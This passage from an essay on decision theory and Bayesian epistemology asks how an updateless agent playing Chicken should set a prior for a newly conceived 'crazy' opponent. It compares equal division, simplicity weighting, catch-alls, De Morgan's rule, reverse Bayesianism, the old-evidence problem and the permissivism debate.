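Any positive weight avoids this problem. If the friend gives "leftist" a share of d and divides the rest equally, he will pay only £(1 − d) for each bet. He then gains £3d if Jan holds one of the original positions and loses £(3 − 3d) if she doesn't. With d = 0.001, he would gain £0.003 or lose £2.997. The argument therefore excludes 0 but doesn't favour 0.5 over 0.001. It also applies only to hypotheses that were possible given what the agent knew at time 0. If Alice knew then that the organisers had banned every driver who dares regardless, she could leave C at 0.

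### Equal division

Equal division, the method Jan's friend used, needs only a list of hypotheses. Some Bayesians choose, from the probabilities that fit the evidence, those with the greatest Shannon entropy, a measure of how unopinionated they are. When the list is finite and there is no evidence to fit, this method also gives every hypothesis the same probability.

For Alice, a list of N and C gives p(C) = 1/2. But suppose she notices that there are two kinds of crazy predictor: those who enjoy crashing and those who have sworn never to swerve. Her list now has three items, and C's total rises to 2/3, although she has learned nothing that makes an unconditional darer more likely. If she divides the normal predictors instead, C's total falls. With k kinds of N and m kinds of C,

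p(C) = m / (k + m)

Ten kinds of N and one of C give 1/11, which is below the threshold of 1/10, so she dares.

Alice could divide her probability between N and C first, and only then among the kinds of each. This keeps p(C) at 1/2, but she would need a reason to treat that division as the basic one. She might do better to count only differences in behaviour that affect her payoffs. A predictor can dare or swerve against the policy dd, and dare or swerve against ds, so there are four patterns:

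- N swerves against dd and dares against ds.
- C dares against both.
- The timid type swerves against both.
- A perverse type dares against dd and swerves against ds.

If each kind of predictor has a probability of 1/4, always daring has an expected value of −5 and swerving when dared has an expected value of −0.5, so Alice should swerve. But equal division makes a predictor who always acts against his own interest as likely as one who always acts in it. Alice knows enough about people to reject that, and there is no way to include that knowledge when dividing the probability equally.

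### Simplicity

The rule Alice used earlier halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra assumption it needs. If C needs k more assumptions than N, then

p(C) = 1 / (2ᵏ + 1)

This is 1/9 for three extra assumptions and 1/17 for four, so counting one more or one fewer can change her policy.

Splitting a hypothesis causes less trouble under this rule than under equal division. If crazy predictors come in two kinds, and specifying the kind takes one more assumption, each kind gets half of C's weight, so the total stays the same. The rule also works for an infinite list of hypotheses, whereas infinitely many equal positive shares would add up to more than 1. A hypothesis's complexity also doesn't depend on what Alice has seen since time 0.

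The difficulty is that the number of assumptions depends on where Alice starts. She counts four more for C because she starts with N and describes C as a departure from it. If she starts with behaviour instead, "always dares" describes C completely, whereas describing N requires saying that the other player foresees her policy, has preferences and chooses the best response. If C needs two fewer assumptions on this count, it has four times N's weight, and p(C) = 4/5.

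Macé and colleagues also mention giving more weight to natural hypotheses. That would help Alice discount a predictor who dares only on odd-numbered days, but N and C both seem natural enough. She would also need a reason to think drivers with simple descriptions are more common.

### Taking the probability from a catch-all

If Alice had reserved a probability of r for unlisted types at time 0, C could take a fraction f of it:

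p(C) = f · r

The advantage is that she chose r before she thought of C, so she couldn't have adjusted it to suit a policy. An r of 0.05 is too small to make her swerve, but if r was 0.3 and C gets half of it, p(C) is 0.15 and she swerves.

An agent may have had good reason to reserve some probability for contingencies she hadn't listed. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Nobody has tried it on the scale needed, and its side effects are mostly unknown. A policymaker might prefer to use it under every contingency she can list and still reject it overall, because she gives the unlisted contingencies a high enough probability and a low enough utility.

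Her choice alone doesn't reveal r. Suppose using the technique is better by 2 units if one of the listed contingencies holds and worse by 50 if none does. She should reject it if 50r > 2(1 − r), or r > 1/26. If it would be worse by 200 units, she should reject it if r > 1/101. So an observer who sees her reject it can't tell whether she thinks a surprise is likely or only that it would be disastrous.

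Even if Alice knows r, she has to choose f by judging how likely C is compared with types she still hasn't thought of. If she had no catch-all at time 0, she also has to decide what r should have been.

### How crazy predictors come about

To follow Macé and colleagues' suggestion about evolutionary processes, Alice would estimate what proportion of predictors would be crazy under each process, then average these proportions, weighting each by her prior credence in the process:

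p(C) = Σ q(i) · c(i)

where q(i) is her credence in process i and c(i) is the proportion of crazy predictors it produces.

Imagine two processes. In one, drivers who always dare soon crash and drop out, so only 1% of those still playing are crazy. In the other, a driver with a reputation for always daring does well because opponents swerve, so the habit spreads to 30% of drivers. If Alice gives the reputation process a credence of 0.2,

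p(C) = 0.8 · 0.01 + 0.2 · 0.3 = 0.068

and she dares. If she gives it 0.4, p(C) is 0.126 and she swerves. (Macé and colleagues cite a 2003 model by Abreu and Sethi of how evolution could give players a preference for crashing.)

Splitting C into kinds doesn't affect this answer, because it doesn't change how many drivers always dare. Alice also has to be clear about which drivers count as crazy. Macé and colleagues include those who dare by mistake or because they wrongly predict that Alice will swerve. If 3% of drivers want to crash and another 8% would dare in error, p(C) is 0.11 and she should swerve. If she forgot the second group, she would set p(C) at 0.03 and dare.

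This approach still depends on priors, since Alice needs a credence in each process and may not have thought of them all. But she probably knows more about how drivers learn than about how likely C is in the abstract, and she can check her assumptions one at a time. She must use her time-0 credences, because seeing the predictor dare is evidence for the reputation process.

### The past rate of surprises

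Alice may also have a record of how often she has met a type of driver she hadn't thought of. Naturalists face a similar problem when they ask whether the next specimen will belong to an unknown species. Although they can't list undiscovered species, they can count how often new ones have turned up.

The mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed a rule for such cases in 1838. Zabell (1991) connects it to a theory of random partitions that J. F. C. Kingman had developed for another purpose. A partition groups encounters by type without naming the types. After three encounters, {1, 2}, {3} means that the first two were with one type and the third with another. If the sampling conditions stay the same, this should be as likely as {1}, {2, 3}, since in both cases one type has appeared twice and another once. This symmetry is called partition exchangeability.

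In 1997 Zabell showed that, with some further conditions, this leads to a prediction rule with two parameters, α and θ. Let T be the number of encounters so far, K the number of distinct types met, and n(j) the number of times type j has appeared. Then

P(the next is a new type) = (αK + θ) / (T + θ)

P(the next is known type j) = (n(j) − α) / (T + θ)

where 0 ≤ α < 1 and θ > −α. A higher θ makes new types more likely from the start. With a positive α, each new type that turns up makes further ones more likely. De Morgan's rule is the simplest version, with α = 0 and θ = 1, which gives a new type a probability of 1/(T + 1). If Alice met 19 drivers before time 0 and all were normal, the next has a probability of 1/20 of being a new type and 19/20 of being normal.

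Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, derives the rule from an agent's choices between bets. The agent maximises expected utility and meets four conditions:

- It values bets on two partitions equally if they differ only in the order in which types appeared.
- It doesn't rule out any partition in advance.
- How it values a bet on a known type depends only on how often that type has appeared and on the number of encounters.
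- How it values a bet on a new type depends only on how many types have appeared and on the number of encounters.

An agent satisfies these conditions if and only if its probabilities follow the two-parameter rule. If the value of a bet on a new type depends only on the number of encounters, then α is 0 and we can find θ from a single choice. Suppose that, after one encounter, the agent is indifferent between a sure £z and a bet that pays £1 if the next type is new. If its utility is proportional to money, θ = z/(1 − z). A sure sum of 50p gives θ = 1, which is De Morgan's rule, and 75p gives θ = 3.

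With θ = 3, the probability of a new type after 19 encounters is 3/22, or about 0.14, so Alice might swerve. Schipper's result doesn't determine whether she should value the bet at 50p or 75p, but her record gives some guidance. An agent with θ = 1 initially gives probability 1/19 to all 19 drivers being of one type. With θ = 3, that probability is 1/1,330, so the record is strong evidence against θ = 3 relative to θ = 1. Values of θ close to 0 fit the record best, and they would bring the weight of new types back towards 0.

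De Morgan's rule preserves the ratios between the probabilities of known types when a new one appears. If two of Alice's 19 drivers had been timid, the rule would give N a probability of 17/20 and the timid type 2/20. After one encounter with a new type, these would become 17/21 and 2/21. Schipper shows that partition exchangeability alone doesn't guarantee that the ratios stay the same. A rival rule that Kuipers proposed in 1973 changes them. Under that rule, with one of its parameters set at 2, N goes from 6 times to about 6.6 times as likely as the timid type.

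The rule's main limitation for Alice is that it gives the probability of meeting some new type, not of meeting C. Schipper notes that these beliefs are about whether something new will occur, not what it will be like. So 1/20 is an upper limit on p(C). Alice can get r, the size of the catch-all, from the record, but she still has to choose f. If half of the unknown types would always dare, p(C) is 0.025 with De Morgan's rule and about 0.07 with θ = 3, and she dares in both cases.

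The rule also assumes that the encounters are alike. Schipper points out that a strategic setting differs from sampling, because when an opponent makes a player aware of new types, she can also learn something about the types she already knew. In Chicken, a normal predictor can surprise Alice on purpose. She should leave the present encounter out of the record in any case, since it comes after time 0.

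### What act independence adds

*Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) divides d among several new states by assuming that the results of different acts are independent.

Suppose Alice always dares and can choose to play Rosa or Tom. She had assumed both were normal, but now realises that playing either could end in a crash. She gives each a probability of 0.1 of being crazy. Act independence then determines the rest:

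| | Probability if independent | Probability if the correlation is 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither is crazy | 0.81 | 0.855 |
| Only Rosa is crazy | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| Only Tom is crazy | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| Both are crazy | 0.01 | 0.055 |

If "neither is crazy" covered several old states, they would share the 0.81 in their old ratios. Discovering a new act works in much the same way. If the injured athlete discovers surgery and gives it a 0.3 chance of getting him ready by next month, each of his old states splits in the ratio 0.3 to 0.7.

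Chakravarty and colleagues assume that the agent learns the probabilities for the individual acts when it makes the discovery, so their method doesn't help Alice find the two figures of 0.1. With a single predictor, she would have to supply only p(C), and the method would return that same number.

Independence may also be false. Chakravarty and colleagues give the example of contracting HIV from sharing needles and from unprotected sex, both of which depend on how common the virus is. Rosa and Tom may have learned to drive from the same reckless teacher. If two events have probabilities a and b and a correlation of ρ, the probability of both is

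ab + ρ · √(a(1 − a) · b(1 − b))

With a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both drivers are crazy rises from 0.01 to 0.055, and the total probability of the new states falls from 0.19 to 0.145. So if the drivers are not independent, Alice also needs to know the correlation.

### The same game under each rule

In the basic game against one predictor, with a crash worth −10, Alice should swerve when dared if p(C) is above 1/10. In each row below, she has only the information listed.

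| Rule and inputs | p(C) | Better policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal division between N and C | 0.50 | Swerve when dared |
| Equal division, with ten kinds of N | 0.09 | Always dare |
| Simplicity, three extra assumptions | 0.11 | Swerve when dared |
| Simplicity, four extra assumptions | 0.06 | Always dare |
| Catch-all of 0.3, half of it to C | 0.15 | Swerve when dared |
| Catch-all of 0.05, all of it to C | 0.05 | Always dare |
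| Causal account, credence of 0.4 in the reputation process | 0.13 | Swerve when dared |
| Causal account, credence of 0.2 in the reputation process | 0.07 | Always dare |
| 19 normal drivers, θ = 3, all new types crazy | 0.14 | Swerve when dared |
| 19 normal drivers, θ = 1, all new types crazy | 0.05 | Always dare |

Every rule can support either policy depending on its inputs, so choosing a rule doesn't settle what Alice should do. The inputs would matter less if the value of a crash were far from −10. If it were −100, the threshold would be 1/100 and she should swerve on every row. If it were −1.5, the threshold would be 2/3 and she should always dare. At −10 she has to defend her inputs, and a record of how drivers behaved before time 0 is easier to defend than a count of the assumptions in C.

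## Handling evidence that was already in hand

Alice thinks of the crazy predictor only because the predictor has dared. When she chooses a weight for C, she has already seen the evidence that C explains best, so she has to work out how probable C was without it. Philosophers of science have discussed a similar problem since 1980, which is how a new theory can gain support from facts that everyone already knew.

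### Old evidence and new theories

Glymour (1980) observed in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* that scientists often argue for a theory using data much older than the theory. Copernicus relied on observations astronomers had made over thousands of years. In 1915 Einstein argued that general relativity explained an anomaly in the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun advances slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known about the anomaly for more than half a century, yet other physicists found the argument very powerful.

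The usual Bayesian account of confirmation has no room for this. It counts E as confirming a theory T if P(T | E) is greater than P(T). But if a physicist is already certain of E, then P(E) and P(E | T) are both 1, and

P(T | E) = P(T) · P(E | T) / P(E) = P(T)

A little doubt about E barely helps. If P(T) is 0.1, P(E) is 0.99 and T entails E, conditioning on E raises the probability of T only to about 0.101.

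Evidence that was already in hand raises the problem of old evidence. Its counterpart is the problem of new theories: nobody assigns a theory a probability before someone thinks of it, so the evidence has no prior probability to raise. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, regard the problem of new theories as the more fundamental of the two.

Alice faces both problems. A physicist wants to know how far the old evidence supports the theory, while Alice wants to know what probability C should have had at time 0, before the predictor moved. They both need to start from a probability that doesn't already include the evidence.

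### Credences as they would be without the evidence

One answer is to use the credences an agent would have if it didn't know the evidence E. In that state P(E) is below 1, so E can raise the probability of a theory T in the ordinary way. Colin Howson, the best-known defender of this answer, argued in *The 'Old Evidence' Problem* (1991) that the objections to it were easily dissolved.

The answer works well for coin tosses. Someone who has seen two heads and a tail can still test whether the coin is fair by using the probability that result had before the tosses. Glymour doubted that scientific cases are as clear. Le Verrier calculated the anomaly in Mercury's orbit in the mid-nineteenth century, and Simon Newcomb obtained a larger figure around 1890. Both had cut off an infinite series after its first terms without proving that it converged, so the anomaly might have been a mathematical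 error. Eric Doolittle confirmed it by another method in 1912. Belief in the anomaly grew over decades, so there is no single earlier credence to go back to.

It is also unclear what else an agent should remove along with E. Deleting E and everything that entails it leaves no rule for how probable E should then be. Going back to an earlier period may bring back that period's mistakes. Glymour imagines that astronomers had measured the Sun's bending of light around 1900. A later physicist who removed this measurement by adopting a nineteenth-century outlook would still have expected light to bend, because of the theories of that time. In *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, Hartmann (2024) calls the proposal rather ad hoc and asks how far back the agent should go. In *The Counterfactual Strategy in Resolving the Old Evidence Problem and Its Dilemmas*, Xu (2025)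 questions whether anyone can compute the counterfactual background and whether the resulting credence has a determinate value.

These objections are weaker against a hindsight prior. Alice's evidence is a single event, like a coin toss, and once she has chosen time 0 she knows how far back to go. She still has to remove whatever she inferred from the dare, such as that everyone in the predictor's home town is reckless.

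Glymour also warned that an agent who changes only its credence in E will often end up with incoherent probabilities. He accepted that replacing all its credences at once would presumably avoid this, but he couldn't see how to combine the replacements with the agent's actual beliefs. An open-minded updateless agent doesn't have to combine them, because it judges its policies by the rebuilt prior alone.

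Howson eventually gave up his answer, a position he had held for decades, and confirmed this to the blog Error Statistics. *Putting on the Garber Style* (Howson 2017) argues that a subjective Bayesian, for whom probabilities are a person's degrees of belief, can't assume P(E) < 1 while being certain of E. Under a squared-error penalty, someone who is certain of E and forecasts 0.5 expects to lose 0.25, but would expect to lose nothing by forecasting 1. This argument would apply to Alice if her hindsight prior were a forecast of what the predictor has done. But she uses it only to compare policies, and can do so while believing that the predictor dared.

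### Learning that the theory explains the evidence

Another answer is that Einstein did learn something in 1915, namely that his theory entailed the anomaly. Glymour had thought this close to the truth, although he doubted that entailment was exactly the right relation. In 1983 Garber developed the idea into a model in which an agent can be uncertain whether a theory T entails evidence E. Discovering that it does can then raise T's probability, even though P(E) was already 1.

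The model has to give some logical truths a probability below 1, which the standard rules of probability forbid. Garber treated "T entails E" (the theory entails the evidence) as a basic sentence with no internal structure, so that the rules wouldn't require it to have probability 1. Howson objected that this merely hides the incoherence. He also thought it bizarre that a purely mathematical fact should confirm a theory about planets. Physicists took the motion of Mercury itself to support general relativity, and Garber's account implies that they were mistaken about what supported the theory.

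Hartmann and Branden Fitelson proposed a version in 2015 that doesn't depend on strict entailment. Their agent also considers the propositions that T adequately explains E and that T's best competitor does. They showed that if the agent's probabilities meet four conditions, learning that T explains E raises the probability of T, whatever the value of P(E). Howson's charge of incoherence extends to this model, because an agent that knows what counts as a good explanation should be able to work out whether T provides one.

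Jan Sprenger combined the two approaches, so that the agent learns about the explanation from a standpoint that excludes its belief in the evidence E. Pregel (2023) replies that this doesn't address how an insight raised scientists' confidence when they already knew E.

These answers suggest that Alice could let the dare back into her prior by finding C credible because it explains what happened so well. C's ability to explain a dare is a reason to believe C only if there was a dare to explain. At time 0, she could have worked out that a crazy predictor would dare without gaining any reason to think she was facing one.

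### Why physicists can be vague about the prior

Howson replaced his earlier answer with an objective form of Bayesianism, in which the probability of E given a hypothesis depends only on that hypothesis and the background information. Knowing that E is true therefore doesn't raise that probability to 1. He calculates the odds on T after E by multiplying the earlier odds by the likelihood ratio, P(E | T) / P(E | not T).

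Astronomers put the anomaly in Mercury's orbit at 45 seconds of arc per century, plus or minus 5, and general relativity predicted 43. So the probability of the data was practically 1 given general relativity and tiny given the classical theory, its only serious rival. With such a large likelihood ratio, any non-negligible prior for general relativity leads to a high posterior, so Howson sees no need to put a number on the prior.

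Alice can't be vague about her prior, because her choice of policy depends on it. If she only wanted to know what to believe after seeing the evidence, an overwhelming likelihood ratio would make the prior unimportant.

### The food inspector

Wenmackers and Romeijn give a full account of how to assign a prior to a late hypothesis and then evaluate it against old data. In their example, a food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She considers two hypotheses, which she thinks are equally likely. If the kitchen takes proper precautions, each dish has a 1% chance of being infected. If it doesn't, the chance is 20%. All five tests come back positive.

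The probability of five positives is 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ for a clean kitchen and 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 for a dirty one, so she now thinks a dirty kitchen is 3.2 million times as likely as a clean one. But five positives would be surprising even in a dirty kitchen. It occurs to her that the test strips might be contaminated, in which case every test would be positive. She orders no more food, and wants to know what she can infer about the strips from the five results.

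Wenmackers and Romeijn call their approach open-minded Bayesianism. Its agents always allow for a catch-all, which here contains every hypothesis about the test results that the inspector hasn't stated. Wenmackers and Romeijn describe two ways of handling the catch-all.

In the vocal version, neither the catch-all's prior, τ, nor the probability it gives to the evidence has a definite value. Each stated hypothesis has the prior it would have had without a catch-all, multiplied by 1 − τ. The unknown quantities cancel when the inspector compares two stated hypotheses, so she can still calculate the figure of 3.2 million. When she realizes that the strips might be contaminated, she divides τ into a prior for this new hypothesis and a smaller τ for whatever remains. She sets the new prior as of the time before the tests, then conditions on all five results. If the three stated hypotheses have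 equal priors, contaminated strips end up 1 / 0.00032 = 3,125 times as likely as a dirty kitchen.

In the silent version, the inspector assigns no probability to the catch-all, and all her probabilities are conditional on the truth being among the stated hypotheses. When a new hypothesis appears, she gives it a post-test probability and scales down the others to make room. Wenmackers and Romeijn compare this probability to a postponed prior. They point out that she could work backwards from it to the prior she must have had, but nothing requires her to. She could give the strips 0.9 or 0.01, and it isn't clear that the five results would have affected either figure.

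"New Theory about Old Evidence" (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) recommends a hybrid approach. The agent stays silent about hypotheses it has not yet formulated while its list is stable, and becomes vocal about them when a new one appears. It then has to give the new hypothesis a retroactive prior and test that hypothesis on the old data. The paper acknowledges that the resulting probabilities are conditional on the list containing the truth. In its example, a food inspector learns only what to believe if one of her three hypotheses is true.

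Both versions keep the ratios between the old hypotheses, and Steele and Stefánsson say the rule is in effect reverse Bayesianism. The vocal version is the useful one for a hindsight prior because it produces a probability that doesn't yet take the evidence into account. Alice can use that probability without conditioning on the evidence. But if unlisted types could change which policy is best, she can't leave τ indefinite as Wenmackers and Romeijn do.

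A standard Bayesian whose list of hypotheses includes the true one will, under the right conditions, eventually come to predict as that hypothesis does. Sterkenburg and De Heide (2021) show in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* that Wenmackers and Romeijn's agent lacks this guarantee, and they offer a revised version that keeps a form of it.

A hypothesis proposed after the evidence is in can cause trouble because it can be made to fit that evidence. After ten tosses of a fair coin, someone can propose that the coin was bound to produce exactly that sequence, followed by nothing but heads. This hypothesis gives the data a probability of 1, compared with 1/1,024 for a fair coin. With a retroactive prior of 0.1, its posterior is 0.99. If the next toss is tails, someone can propose another hypothesis that fits all eleven. An agent should therefore not give a hypothesis a generous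 prior because it fits data that its inventor had already seen.

### The posterior of a late hypothesis

The calculation is simple when there is no catch-all. Let w be the retroactive prior of the new hypothesis and l the probability it gives to the evidence E. Under the old prior, the probability of E was

P(E) = Σ P(Hi) · P(E | Hi)

where the sum runs over the old hypotheses. Making room for the new one multiplies each P(Hi) by 1 − w, so together the old hypotheses now contribute (1 − w)P(E) to the probability of the evidence. The new hypothesis contributes wl. Its posterior is its own contribution divided by the total:

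posterior = wl / (wl + (1 − w)P(E))

The food inspector's old prior gave five positives a probability of about 0.00016. If she thinks a prior of 1/3 for contaminated strips is far too high and uses w = 0.001 instead, the posterior with l = 1 is still about 0.86.

Now take w = 0.1, l = 0.9 and P(E) = 0.1. The new hypothesis contributes 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.09 and the old ones contribute 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.09, so the posterior is 0.5. Suppose the agent then forgets that 0.5 already reflects E, uses it as the prior and conditions again:

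0.5 · 0.9 / (0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.1) = 0.9

The agent has counted the same evidence twice. E is nine times as probable on the new hypothesis as on the old ones, so each use of it multiplies the odds by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1 and then to 9:1. The mistake is easy to make because a hypothesis prompted by E seems plausible from the moment it comes to mind, and the agent may treat that first impression as a prior.

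If the agent suspects that its first impression, q, already includes E, it can work backwards:

w = q · P(E) / (q · P(E) + (1 − q) · l)

With q = 0.5 this gives 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.45) = 0.1, the original prior. The correction assumes that q includes E exactly once.

Another error is to leave the new hypothesis out of the total. Glymour showed that this makes the probabilities incoherent. Dividing each contribution by the 0.09 from the old hypotheses gives them a combined posterior of 1 and the new hypothesis a posterior of 1 too.

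Conditioning doesn't disturb the ratios between old hypotheses that the agent has kept. For any two of them, A and B,

P+(A | E) / P+(B | E) = [(1 − w) · P(A) · P(E | A)] / [(1 − w) · P(B) · P(E | B)]

The factor 1 − w cancels, leaving P(A | E) / P(B | E), the ratio the agent would have had after E without the new hypothesis. The inspector still thinks that a dirty kitchen with good strips is 3.2 million times as likely as a clean kitchen with good strips.

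This holds only if P(E | A) and P(E | B) stay the same, and the agent has to check what A and B now mean. The inspector assumed the strips were good when she formed her old hypotheses. If contaminated strips are equally likely in either kind of kitchen, "the kitchen is clean" now includes half of the new hypothesis. With w = 1/3, the probability that the kitchen is clean returns to almost exactly 1/2 after the tests. She also has to change her description of the evidence from "five infected dishes" to "five dishes that tested positive".

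### What the predictor's dare does to p(C)

Under Alice's old prior, and with her plan always to dare, the probability that the predictor would dare was 0. A crazy predictor always dares, so l = 1. For any positive w, the posterior of C is

w · 1 / (w · 1 + (1 − w) · 0) = 1

If Alice updates in the ordinary way, she becomes certain of C, whether w was 0.5 or one in a million. She then swerves, because daring would mean a crash.

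If an open-minded Alice used this probability of 1 as p(C) in her hindsight prior, always daring would be worth −10 and swerving when dared would be worth −1. She would then swerve whatever weight C had deserved at time 0, so she would be acting as an ordinary updater while claiming to follow a prior. If that weight was 0.02, she would do 0.8 worse on average than if she always dared.

She still takes the dare into account when she leaves it out of p(C). A policy specifies what she does if the predictor dares, so the dare determines which part of the policy she carries out. The −10 in the calculation is the crash that follows if she meets C and doesn't swerve.

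The result can be hard to accept because, with p(C) at 0.02, Alice dares even though, if she is right about N, only a crazy predictor would have dared against her, and they will crash. She accepts this for the same reason an updateless agent pays Omega after the coin lands heads: the policy does better on average, since it makes a normal predictor swerve in 98 cases out of 100. Anyone who thinks she should swerve here is objecting to updateless choice in general, and raising p(C) to avoid the crash would only hide that objection.

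The strength of the evidence also depends on her policy. If her policy is to swerve when dared, N will foresee this and dare, just as C would. The dare then has a probability of 1 on both hypotheses, so the posterior of C is w. She therefore can't work out what the dare shows about the predictor until she knows what she will do, which is another reason to set p(C) without using the dare.

Certainty of C at least makes the mistake easy to spot. It is harder to notice in a milder case. Suppose Alice knows that she sometimes misreads a swerve as a dare, and that this happens 5% of the time. With w = 0.02, the posterior of C after an apparent dare is

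0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 · 0.05) = 0.29

The correct prior is 0.02, which is below the threshold of 1/10, so Alice should dare. If she used 0.29, which looks like a reasonable prior, she would swerve. Here she can recover 0.02 by working backwards from 0.29. She can't do this when her old prior gave a dare probability 0, because every positive w then leads to a posterior of 1. She has to find w from what she knew at time 0, such as the record of other drivers.

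### Separating awareness growth from learning

A single experience often brings both a new possibility and new information. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont 2021) studies this situation. For example, a patient knows of three diseases that could explain his symptoms, and he assigns probability 1/2 to A, 1/4 to B and 1/4 to C. His doctor then tells him that C has turned out to have two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2. The patient can't condition on this in the usual way, because he had no probability for C2.

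Piermont's rule, extended Bayesianism, treats the change as if it had two steps. First the patient extends his old probabilities to the new distinction, and then he conditions on what he has learned. If he divides C equally, the result is:

| Diagnosis | Old prior | With the new distinction | After ruling out C2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/7 |
| C1 | (part of C) | 1/8 | 1/7 |
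| C2 | (part of C) | 1/8 | 0 |

The rule doesn't determine how to divide C. If the patient had given C1 only 1/20 and C2 the other 1/5, he would end up with 0.625 for A, 0.3125 for B and 0.0625 for C1. In both cases A stays twice as likely as B. Piermont proves that, in general, the ratio between the probabilities of two old events must stay the same if the evidence rules out no part of either. If it rules out part of only one, that event can't become more likely relative to the other.

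Some evidence splits every possibility the agent had considered. Suppose the doctor says instead that each of the three diseases has an early and a late form, and that the patient's is early. No old event is wholly consistent with this, so the old prior puts almost no limit on the new probabilities. If the patient thinks that 1% of A cases are early and 99% of B and C cases are, the probability of A falls from 1/2 to 1/100. The rule requires only that anything with an old probability of 0 stays at 0. Piermont compares such evidence to a paradigm shift.

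An updateless patient whose time 0 came before the call should model his hindsight prior on the third column of the table, which includes the distinction between C1 and C2 but not the test result. He must also leave out anything else the doctor told him about the diseases. If she said that C2 was nine times as common as C1, he shouldn't use that to divide C's probability between them, because he didn't know it at time 0.

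Alice can borrow the two-step structure but not the whole rule. Piermont's first step keeps every old probability unchanged. Her old prior gave "the predictor dares" a probability of 0, so an extension of it would have to give 0 to any type of predictor who always dares. The rule doesn't constrain beliefs after evidence that the old prior treated as impossible, so it lets her become certain of C but doesn't supply a usable p(C). The first step also prevents corrections that a new idea can justify, such as the filmgoer's change from 0.5 to 0.625 for a thriller. Alice's first step has to let her revise old probabilities, including those of 0 and 1, where she now thinks they were wrong given what she knew at time 0. She then compares her policies without taking the second step.

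## Whether more than one reconstructed prior is rational

Even if we leave out the predictor's dare, what Alice knew at time 0 may seem to support a weight of 0.02 for C about as well as a weight of 0.3. Philosophers disagree about whether this can happen. On the uniqueness view, a body of evidence always supports exactly one attitude to a claim, while permissivists think it sometimes supports several. Smith (2023), in *Permissivism*, introduces the dispute by asking whether two jurors with the same evidence, after weeks of complicated testimony, could disagree about the defendant's guilt without either being irrational.

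### What the two views imply

If uniqueness is true, Alice's evidence at time 0 and her present awareness state determine p(C), and her old prior is irrelevant. Pettigrew points out that believers in uniqueness therefore already have an answer to awareness growth, so they need no rule for carrying old credences forward. They would keep Alice's 9:1 ratio of normal to timid predictors only if her evidence still supports it.

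This answer may not help Alice find the number. Some believers in uniqueness tell her to match the "evidential probabilities", the degrees to which her evidence supports each hypothesis, but that gives her no way to calculate them. Others tell her to maximise entropy, which gives a number, but that number depends on how she divides up her list. Still, if uniqueness is true and she is torn between 0.02 and 0.3, at least one of them is a mistake, so she has a reason to keep thinking.

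For a permissivist, there may be no single probability that Alice should have given C. Under interpersonal permissivism, different people can rationally weigh the same evidence differently, but each person has only one rational way to weigh it, so Alice might have to assign 0.02 and Bob 0.3. Under intrapersonal permissivism, Alice herself could rationally assign either. Smith reports that permissivists who believe in several rational approaches to evidence mostly hold the interpersonal view.

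The most permissive position is that no coherent set of credences about what an agent hasn't observed is more justified than any other. De Canson (2020) tries to make this position attractive in *Beliefs About the Unobserved*. She reaches it by asking whether the agent's means of inquiry warrant a credence, instead of whether holding it has good consequences. A weight of 0.9 for C would then be no less justified than 0.02. De Canson also denies that credences held before any evidence are a special case. If an agent has to update by conditioning, justifying its credences at one time justifies them at every other time. So if she is right, Alice can't make p(C) easier to justify by going back to time 0.

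### Reliable methods that disagree

Uniqueness looks implausible when the evidence is thin. Smith asks whether there is just one rational credence, exact to every decimal place, that there are crows within a kilometre of here. In Alice's case, a believer in uniqueness must hold that her scattered impressions of other drivers determine whether p(C) should be 0.09 or 0.11, which fall on opposite sides of her threshold. A defender of uniqueness can reply that the one rational attitude can be a range of credences instead of a single number.

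In a positive argument for permissivism, Titelbaum and Kopec claim that several methods of reasoning are perfectly rational even though they don't always give the same results. In an example of theirs that Smith discusses, ten people have the same evidence but use different methods to judge a series of hypotheses. Each time, nine agree and are right, and one disagrees and is wrong. Nobody can predict who will be wrong, and in the long run each person is wrong a tenth of the time. Each method is therefore right 90% of the time, and it seems rational for each person to believe what their own method supports.

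The best argument for uniqueness concerns an agent who thinks the evidence equally permits believing a claim and disbelieving it. Roger White, whose 2005 paper started the current debate, compares this agent to someone who takes one of two pills at random, where one pill causes belief in the claim and the other causes belief in its negation. Someone who remembers getting a belief this way can't sensibly keep it, and White argues that the agent is no better off.

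Permissivists have two main replies. Miriam Schoenfield says that a rational person regards her own standards for weighing evidence as the most likely to lead to the truth, so it isn't arbitrary for her to stick to them. Smith objects that such a person could never seriously question her standards, because she would always be using them to assess themselves. The second reply, from Titelbaum and Kopec, is that a rational method, unlike a pill, is reliable. But when two people in their room compare answers and disagree, as they will on a fifth of the hypotheses, each is equally likely to be the odd one out. Each then has only an even chance of being right, and Smith thinks that both should suspend judgement in a case like this.

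Alice can run both methods herself, so she is like someone who has already compared answers. Some permissivists avoid White's objection by saying that a case stops being permissive once the agent recognises that it is. That doesn't help her, because she is comparing 0.02 and 0.3 deliberately. She also can't avoid the choice by suspending judgement, since she has to dare or swerve. White's argument gives her good reason not to be confident in either number, but it doesn't show that her evidence favours a third.

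Permissivists have also argued from beliefs that make themselves true. Kopec imagines a scientist with a mind-reading device who will put a cat in a box only if you come to believe that he will. Either belief would turn out to be correct, so perhaps either is rational. Alice's beliefs about what the predictor will do are a little like this, because a normal predictor responds to her policy. But whether he is crazy or normal doesn't depend on what she believes, so this argument gives her no extra freedom over p(C).

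### Six arguments and three norms

If permissivism is true, Alice's old credences might still limit what she can believe after thinking of C. Pettigrew looks for such limits by extending six arguments for conditioning to awareness growth. The arguments come in pairs, one based on the choices that credences lead to and the other on their accuracy, and both arguments in a pair give the same result.

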